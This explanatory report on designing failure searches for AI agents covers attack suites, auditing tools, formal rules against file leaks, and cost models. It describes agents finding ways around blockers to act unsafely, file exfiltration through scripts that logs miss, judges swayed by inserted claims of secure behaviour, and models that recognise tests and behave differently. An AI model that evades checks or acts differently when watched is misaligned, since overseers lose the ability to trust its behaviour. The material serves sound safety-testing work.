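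The agent also fails when the simulated customer lies about the order or hangs up halfway, but these failures aren't evidence of a flaw in the agent. Two models therefore check the failed conversations, and the program rejects a persona if more than 5% of its failures involve a serious error by the simulated customer. The checks also made the final personas better at causing failures on new tasks. With them, the success rate of an agent running GPT-5.4 on telecom support fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 11 without the check on conversations and 4 without an earlier check on the persona's text. In a human audit of 150 failures that had passed the checks, 143 came from a valid task and contained an identifiable mistake by the agent.

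GPT-5.4's average score fell in all 12 settings, by 6 to 34 points, although in four of them the 95% interval includes zero change. The median fall across seven agents and four kinds of task was 23 points. Many of the failures followed a pattern. For example, when the customer gave little information, the agent often trusted a report without verifying it.

The logged searches took 430 to 690 runs per setting. Together, the experiments took about 32,600 search runs and 19,000 test runs and cost an estimated $7,300, or roughly 14 cents per run. At that price, a 500-run search costs about $70.

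The search is useful because it finds failures that cooperative customers don't cause. The number of failures alone wouldn't justify it. On food-delivery tasks, the search took 530 runs, and the agent's success rate fell from 67% to 42%, so finding a failure took 1.7 runs on average instead of 3. But 530 runs with the ordinary customer would have produced about 175 failures without any search.

Xie and colleagues gave another persona search, PPol, the same objective and number of search runs as TIPER, and TIPER caused larger falls in all eight comparisons. They didn't include a random baseline in which GPT-5.5 writes the same number of personas without seeing any results, so we can't tell how much the feedback contributed.

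The personas' effect also depended on which model played the customer. When a different model followed the same instructions on the telecom tasks, the fall shrank from 25 points to 4 or 5. On food delivery it shrank to 6 or 13. The search had partly adapted to one simulated customer, much as a search in a driving simulator can exploit simulator faults that don't exist on real roads. The study didn't include trials with real customers, which would be the equivalent of test-track trials.

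### Large test suites

Some projects generate thousands of different situations instead of searching for the next one. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and edit files on a user's computer. Its program writes an ordinary task with several turns, sets up the files the task needs, and then adds an attack. It can place the attack in one message or file, or spread it over several turns so that no single message looks harmful.

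The resulting suite has 2,254 cases, which the researchers ran with 11 different language models controlling the agent. Existing attack methods triggered the unsafe behavior in 22.9% of cases on average, and the new ones in 47.4%. If each model ran each case once, there were about 24,800 runs, and the total of more than 20 billion tokens averaged over 800,000 per run, far more than BOA used on any of its prompts.

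Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, built 1,600 cases by combining kinds of harm, methods of attack and software environments. For each case, a language model writes a small program that checks the files, records and tool calls after the run to see whether the harm occurred. A second agent plays the attacker and adapts its messages during the run. It succeeded in 93.9% of cases on average when it controlled both the user's messages and some of the tool results.

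Neither project uses the results of one run to choose the next case, so neither is a falsification search in the sense of the earlier sections. Choosing cases that way is unnecessary at these failure rates, because a tester who picked cases at random would see a violation in the first or second run. The rates apply to deliberate attacks, however, and a suite of 2,254 cases could easily contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 47,000 runs of ordinary use.

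### Automated auditors

An *auditing agent* is a language model that investigates another model much as a human tester would. A prominent example is Anthropic's open-source tool Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions). A researcher supplies a hypothesis about how a model might misbehave, which takes only minutes of work to test. The auditing agent then holds long conversations with the model, simulating users and tools, and Petri scores and summarizes what the model did.

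Within a conversation, the auditor can follow up on a suspicious answer, so it makes some of the choices that an acquisition function makes in Bayesian optimization. But it doesn't explicitly estimate where failures are likely or how uncertain that estimate is. It also mainly saves researchers' time, and a team could save many hours without reducing the number of runs needed to find each failure.

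Petri has the same weakness as the simulated customers and the driving simulators. If the model notices that the situation is artificial, it may behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added measures to make the tests harder to recognize, along with 70 scenarios. Version 3.0 followed in May with an add-on called Dish, which can run the tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behavior in depth, so a team can survey broadly with Petri and follow up with Bloom.

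Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now develops Petri, so Anthropic no longer controls the tool that tests its models.

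## Designing a search for a costly agent evaluation

Engineers who search for failures in aircraft and cars usually have a formal rule, a margin that shrinks as a run gets closer to breaking the rule, and a cheaper simulator to try first. None of the agent studies described so far had all three. A hypothetical example shows what it would take to have them for an agent. An office agent reads files, writes documents and sends email for a company's staff, and it must never send a file outside the company without approval. The tools and prices below are also invented, and nobody has run this search.

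### A rule over tool calls

Signal temporal logic describes measured quantities such as speed, but an agent's log is a list of separate events. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) works on such lists. It has "always", "eventually" and "until", and it counts events instead of seconds. Some versions can also look back, with operators such as "once", meaning "now or at some earlier event". A first attempt at the rule is

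always (outside send → once approval).

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, similarly defines a safe plan as one whose finite list of events satisfies a temporal formula.

This formula is too weak, because a single approval would permit the agent to send every file. The rule has to tie each approval to a particular file and recipient. Agent-C, a rule language that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, developed for customer-service agents, can do this. Its authors use it for rules such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". A *Before* rule names a call, a condition on that call, an earlier call that must exist, and a condition linking the two:

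Before an agent sends a file to someone outside the company, it must call ask with the same file and recipient and receive the output "approved". This rule can be written as Before(send(file = *f*, to = *r*), *r* is outside the company, ask(file = *g*, to = *q*), *g* = *f* and *q* = *r* and the output was "approved").

Whenever the agent sends file *f* to an outsider *r* at time *t*, it must have asked to send *f* to *r* and received approval at an earlier time *t*′. Here is the rule applied to a short log.

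| Event | Agent's call | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open payroll.xlsx | contents | kept |
| 2 | Ask to send summary.pdf to the auditor | approved | kept |
| 3 | Send summary.pdf to the auditor | sent | kept |
| 4 | Send payroll.xlsx to the auditor | sent | broken |

The first formula would have passed event 4, because an approval came before it.

Even under the stronger rule, the agent could get approval for summary.pdf, paste the payroll into it and then send it. To prevent this, the approval tool can return a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes whenever the contents do, and the rule can require the file to have the same fingerprint when the agent sends it. Agent-C allows this because its conditions can refer to the output of an earlier call and to the current state of a tool.

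A person should write the rule, because a wrong one would invalidate every run that follows. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language is not LTL, though, and Kamath and colleagues had more success translating policies into Agent-C. A few made-up logs like the one above are enough to test the rule.

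A company that can check the rule automatically could also block every send that breaks it. Agent-C does this, and raised GPT-5's compliance with the policies in simulated customer-service tasks from 83.7% to 100%. Blocking is the right first step, but it stops only the actions that the rule describes. In a study that Dantas and colleagues cite, a blocker stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still finished fewer than one task in 20 without a violation or a mistake, because they found other ways to act unsafely. This result comes from a single study, and the survey gives its lowest certainty grade to seven of the field's nine main claims. Still, the result suggests running the search with the blocker on and looking for ways around it.

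### What the log leaves out

An agent can leak a file without calling the send tool, for example by running a script that uploads the file or by saving it to a folder that the company shares with a supplier. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling …* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a checker misses if it reads only the log. The paper's framework, RAS-Eval, also uses rules in LTL, but they can refer to the state of the computer after each event, such as whether a particular file exists. The table shows what share of 200 attacks of each kind the checker counted as successful, depending on what it could observe.

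| Where the attacker hid the attack | Log only | Log and final state | Log and state throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text returned by a tool | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| A tool's description | 91.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Code in a downloaded skill | 7.0% | 20.0% | 94.5% |
| Code inside a tool | 0% | 96.5% | 100% |

The log was enough to detect the violation when the agent carried out the harmful step as a tool call. It was almost useless when a script did the damage, and even checking the final state did not reveal attacks that erased their traces. The office agent's test environment should therefore record all traffic leaving the network. The tester can plant a unique marker phrase in each confidential file and search the outgoing traffic for it, but this would miss a file that the agent encrypts or paraphrases.

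Only a person or a model can judge the retold case, and model judges are inconsistent. Fu and colleagues made harmless changes to records of agents' runs, such as adding a sentence that claimed the agent had behaved securely, shortening the record or deleting the agent's reasoning. At least one of four such changes altered a language-model judge's security verdict in 25.4% of cases. For a judge that could also run commands and inspect files, the figure was 40.9%. The formal checker never changed its verdict, because it doesn't read the text that changed. Better evidence of its accuracy is that automatically written security rules agreed with the hand-written checks of AgentDojo, an established benchmark, in 95.2% of cases.

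The formal check is also fast. It took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 37 to 59 seconds for the language-model judge and 91 to 104 for the judge with tools. Checking after every event would raise the total to at most about 11 seconds per run.

### A margin for discrete actions

The rule gives only pass or fail, so the search needs another measure of how close a run came to a violation. It could count the steps that remained, as Abbas and colleagues counted gear changes. An agent that hasn't opened a confidential file is three steps from a violation, one that has opened it is two steps away, and one that has attached it to an outside message is one step away. The count takes little computation and is always the same for the same log. But preparing an outside message is part of the agent's ordinary work, so many harmless runs would score 1 and the search couldn't choose between them.

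A model judge could rate each run from 0 to 10 instead. This would distinguish an agent that considered skipping approval from one that never did, but the scores would be noisy because the judge is inconsistent.

The most informative margin would be the probability that the agent goes on to break the rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from past runs. It reduces each moment of a run to a few yes/no facts and counts how often agents move from one combination of facts to another. It treats the result as a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If a violation is permanent, the chance of reaching one from state *i* within *h* steps is the entry from *i* to "violation" in **P**ʰ, where **P** is the table of transition probabilities.

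Suppose an agent with a confidential file open attaches it to an outside message 10% of the time, and with the message ready it skips approval 2% of the time. The risk of a violation is 2% with the message ready and 0.2% with only the file open. But the 2% has to be estimated from observed violations. If the past runs contain none, the estimated risk is zero in every state, or it depends on the small constant that Wang and colleagues add to every permitted transition so that unseen ones don't count as impossible. The method therefore works worst for the rare failures that a search is meant to find.

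The published accuracy of such models also needs careful interpretation. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, fitted Markov chains to runs of an agent on 40 tasks, some of which involved reading sensitive data and then sending email. Their monitor caught 36 of 38 violating runs (94.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe ones (11.8%). A language-model judge that assessed each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. The type of task could explain the monitor's whole advantage. Over all 357 runs, the agent broke the rules in 180 of 200 communication and data-handling runs but in only 6 of 157 technical ones. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without looking at what the agent did, would have caught 96.8% of the violating runs and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the safe ones. Nearly all of the office agent's work is of those two types, so these results give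 little reason to expect the monitor to tell that agent's risky runs from its safe ones.

A more direct method is to stop the run just before the critical step and measure what the agent would do next. The tester restores the log up to the point where the message is ready, asks the model for its next action 200 times, and carries out none of them. Each sample takes one model call instead of a whole run. If none of the 200 skips approval, the probability at that point is below about 1.5%, by the rule of three. A developer with access to the model's word probabilities could measure much smaller probabilities, as Jones and colleagues did for harmful chatbot answers. Most outside testers lack this access, which BOA also needs.

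The search can combine these measures by comparing the number of remaining steps first and using the probability of the unsafe next action to break ties. The margin is only a guide for the search, and checking the network record against the rule determines whether a violation happened.

### Inputs and repeated runs

As in robot testing, searching over a few named conditions is easier than searching over raw text. For the office agent, these might be the type of task, the recipient, the sensitivity of the file, the deadline, the approver's response and whether any tools fail. If each of these six conditions has five possible values, there are 15,625 combinations. A language model can propose the next combination, as in the gearbox competition, and write the emails and files that fit it.

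Some of these conditions deserve extra attention. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, notes that simulated environments tend to leave out ambiguity, unreliable tools and the conflict between finishing a task and obeying a rule. An approval system that times out an hour before a deadline involves all three. The tester also has to decide in advance which tests are fair. If an employee falsely claims that the manager has agreed, the agent should still ask for approval, because the rule requires an approval in the log. If the approval system returns a false "approved", an agent that relies on it hasn't done anything wrong.

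The same input can give different results from run to run. If an input leads to a violation in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it, and 20 runs still have a 36% chance. Running every input 20 times would waste most of the budget, so a search could run each one three times on the cheap test and repeat only those with the smallest margins. It should rank inputs by their estimated chance of a violation, not by their average margin, because an input with a large average margin can still fail occasionally.

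After finding a violation, the tester should rerun the input to measure how often the agent fails on it, leaving the original run out of the count. The search selected the input because that run failed, so including that run would inflate the measured failure rate.

### Cheaper tests and what they predict

The closest equivalent of a fast driving simulator is a language model that simulates the agent's tools. When the agent calls the email system, the model writes a plausible reply and no email is sent. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, took about 15 minutes where real test environments took about 8 hours. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks.

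An emulator's realism depends on the information it has. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested emulated tools at OpenAI on about 120,000 records of employees using a coding agent. A second model had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was emulated. With a basic emulator, it chose the emulated version only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the emulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. For the office agent, this means building tests from the company's own past tasks, with names and private details removed.

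Realistic replies don't guarantee accurate failure rates. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur after release. Most forecasts for three models were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast, for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. The main cause was a mismatch between the test environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

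Two other ways to reduce the cost of agent tests are less suitable here because they predict ability rather than safety violations. EarlyEval, by Shi and colleagues, stops a run once its outcome is predictable. It uses one classifier to recognize runs that will succeed and another to recognize runs that will fail, both trained on more than 21,000 completed runs by other agents. At the recommended settings, it saved 13% to 26% of steps on three benchmarks, and its predictions were 89% to 97% accurate. The failure classifier was reliable throughout, but the success classifier was much weaker outside one programming benchmark.

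A safety test can't stop a run at the point where an ability test can. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the agent fixes a bug at step 23 of 45 and spends the remaining steps testing. Stopping at step 23 gives the right score for ability, but it would miss a confidential file sent at step 40. A tester can stop a run once the rule is broken, because nothing later can undo the violation, but this saves almost nothing when violations are rare. Training a similar classifier on violations would also be difficult, because if they occur once in 1,000 runs, 21,000 runs contain about 21 examples.

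*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's average score on an agent benchmark without running the agent. It uses the model's answers to selected questions from ordinary benchmarks, such as short coding and reasoning problems. For 14 models and four agent benchmarks, the predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average, at under 1% of the cost. But because PACE gives one number per model, it can't show which task would make the office agent leak a file. An error of 4 points is also larger than most failure rates worth searching for.

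A text-only proxy for safety is also risky because giving a model tools may change how safely it behaves. Yu and Carroll (2026) tested this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* by giving models the same prompts with and without working tools in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. They conclude that it does, and that text-only tests are not enough to judge an agent. Asking the office agent whether it would send the payroll file is therefore a poor substitute for letting it try.

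For the office agent, a tester could reasonably sample next actions from stored logs, then run whole tasks with emulated tools, and then run the most suspicious inputs in a full copy of the company's systems. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes a further stage of limited, monitored real work in which a person approves any consequential action. If the tester runs the same inputs in both the emulator and the full copy, the multi-fidelity equation for driving simulators could help correct the emulator's scores.

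### The cost of a confirmed failure

Whether a cheap test saves money depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose the tester draws inputs at random, runs the cheap test on each, and does a full run only on those it flags. Let *c* be the cost of a cheap test and *C* the cost of a full run. Let *p* be the share of inputs that fail in a full run, *s* the share of those failures that the cheap test flags, and *f* the share of safe inputs that it flags by mistake.

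Each input costs *c*, plus *C* if the test flags it, which happens with probability *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. It produces a confirmed failure with probability *ps*. Dividing the cost by the yield gives

cost per confirmed failure = (*c* + (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)*C*) / (*ps*).

With full runs alone, the cost is *C*/*p*. The table uses *c* = 1, *C* = 50 and *p* = 0.01.

| Test | *s* | *f* | Cost per confirmed failure |
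|---|---|---|---|
| Full runs only | – | – | 5,000 |
| Cheap test | 0.7 | 0.05 | 546 |
| Cheap test with half the false alarms | 0.7 | 0.025 | 370 |
| Cheap test that costs nothing | 0.7 | 0.05 | 404 |
| As accurate as the step-by-step judge in *SafetyDrift* | 0.526 | 0.382 | 3,835 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,200 |

The 546 consists of 143 for cheap tests, 50 for the full run that confirms the failure, and 354 for full runs on false alarms. Halving the false alarms therefore saves more than making the cheap test free.

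Rearranging the formula shows when the cheap test is worth using:

*c*/*C* < (1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*).

If the test flags failing and safe inputs equally often, *s* − *f* is zero and the test saves nothing, even if it is free. As failures become very rare, the saving approaches a factor of *s* / (*c*/*C* + *f*), which is 10 for the first cheap test in the table. A free test with the same accuracy would save at most a factor of 14.

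ToolEmu's results don't include these numbers. Reviewers rejected 31.2% of the failures it flagged, whereas *f* is the share of safe cases that a test flags. With *p* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.7, a test that was right in 68.8% of its alarms would have an *f* of only 0.3%. The first cheap test in the table has an *f* of 5%, and only 12% of its alarms are correct.

An emulator can save money and still miss most failures. Suppose it makes violations appear 21 times too rare, as the worst forecast by Williams and colleagues did, and never gives a false alarm. Then *s* is about 0.05 and a confirmed failure costs about 2,150, less than half the price of using full runs alone. But the emulator would miss 95% of the failures, and those might all have the same cause.

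The tester has to measure *s* on full runs chosen without using the cheap test. Finding 20 failures that way costs about 100,000 units. The cheap test saves about 4,450 units per failure, so the measurement recovers its cost only after the search finds about 22 more failures. The estimate would also be rough, because if the cheap test flagged 14 of the 20 failures, the 95% interval for *s* would run from 46% to 88%.

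### When to stop

The first stage of the search should use random inputs, because they might find a violation quickly and they support a bound if they don't. Suppose that *n* random inputs go through the cheap test, every flagged input gets a full run, and no run breaks the rule. The rule of three then bounds *ps* at 3/*n*, so

*p* < 3 / (*ns*).

With *s* = 0.7, reaching a bound of 0.1% takes about 4,300 inputs and uses about 15,000 units. Reaching the same bound with full runs alone would take 3,000 runs and use 150,000 units. The saving depends on knowing *s*. If *s* is actually 0.35, the true bound is 0.2%.

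The directed stage comes next. It doesn't support such a bound, so the tester has to fix its budget in advance. With 5,000 units, the tester could make 2,500 emulated runs and 50 full ones. The search ends when the agent breaks the rule in a full run or the budget runs out. If the developer wants several different faults to repair, the search can continue after the first violation while budget remains.

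To learn how much evidence of safety a failed search provides, the tester can plant a fault, such as a hidden instruction to skip approval when a deadline is less than an hour away, and check whether the same search finds it. Ten successes in ten searches would show with 95% confidence that the search finds this fault at least 74% of the time. Ten searches would use 25,000 units in emulated runs alone, more than the whole evaluation, so the check makes sense mainly for a search that a company will reuse on many versions of its agent. The check also provides little evidence about whether the search would find faults that are harder to find than the planted one.

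No affordable budget is large enough to find the rarest failures reliably. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

### When the search finds the checker's mistakes

A search guided by a judge's score looks for inputs that the judge rates as unsafe, whether or not they are. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be in training a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When the researchers trained the robot using scores from Robometer, a model that rates robots' performance from camera images, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When they used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and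 wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that barely moved anything, which are easy to recognize. Compared with wrong-drawer failures alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

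The mathematics of the training explains the result. In its ideal form, training changes the share of each outcome according to

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β),

where a smaller β means stronger optimization. A search over test inputs need not follow this formula exactly, but it has the same tendency. Suppose that 1% of the office agent's runs are real leaks and 2% are harmless lookalikes, such as sending a file that is already public. The judge gives both a danger score of 0.8 and everything else 0.1. With β = 0.2, real leaks rise to 17% of runs and lookalikes to 34%. The search finds many more leaks, but two out of three alarms are still false. A value of *f* measured on random inputs would therefore be too low for the directed stage.

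Luo and colleagues derive a check that a tester can make before optimizing. An outcome becomes more common under optimization if it scores higher than the outcomes it competes with, so the tester only needs to score a sample of ordinary runs and compare the average for each group. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies. For the office agent, the tester would collect harmless lookalikes and see whether the judge scores them above the average run.

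They repaired this by editing the video to put back any object that the instruction hadn't mentioned and then scoring it again, so the robot no longer got credit for moving the wrong drawer. A tester could similarly change one fact in the office agent's log, for example by making the recipient an employee, and have the judge score it again. If the danger score stays high, it doesn't come from the rule about outside recipients.

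An emulator can mislead the search in the same way. If it sometimes fails to keep track of the manager's approval of a file, the search will find the inputs that cause this error. The full run should therefore use real tools and determine the verdict from the rule and the network record, without the judge's score.

### Tests that the agent recognizes

The office agent may also notice that it is being tested, which is easy for current models. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test. It said yes for 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional evaluations and for 5.38% of real conversations. Because the model was asked directly, its answers show that it can detect tests but not whether it was thinking about being tested during the runs.

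Models say they may be in a test much less often when nobody asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found such suspicions in 19% of hazardous tests with a single response and 6% of those in which the model controlled a robot step by step. Most of these suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

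The effect of suspicion on behavior is less clear. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, the measured rate would be about 36% instead of 39% in a test that aroused suspicion in 19% of episodes. The error would be much larger if the model often recognized tests without mentioning it. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid after deciding that the evaluators probably wanted it to.

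Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which doing so had little effect on their answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. This doubt can be enough to stop an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model because the model had too often mentioned being tested.

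An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can help or mislead a directed search. If the office agent is more careful when it suspects a test, artificial-looking inputs will produce few violations and the search will move toward realistic ones. If the agent is less careful because it thinks nothing is real, the search will move toward artificial inputs and find failures that don't occur at work. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, in which all six models behaved worse in evaluations than in real use, suggests that the second case can happen. The tester should therefore check whether the inputs with the smallest margins are also the easiest to recognize as tests.

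Building tests from real tasks helps keep an agent from recognizing them. When Williams and colleagues regenerated replies to real conversations, the rate of signs of test recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in actual use. In traditional evaluations designed to detect misaligned behavior, the model said that it was being tested at least 67 times as often as in actual use. However, retraining an agent to fix its failures can make it more likely to recognize tests. *The Evaluation Differential* cites training against scheming that reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from that awareness. After retraining the office agent on the failures found in the search, a developer should measure both the violation rate and how often the agent recognizes the tests.
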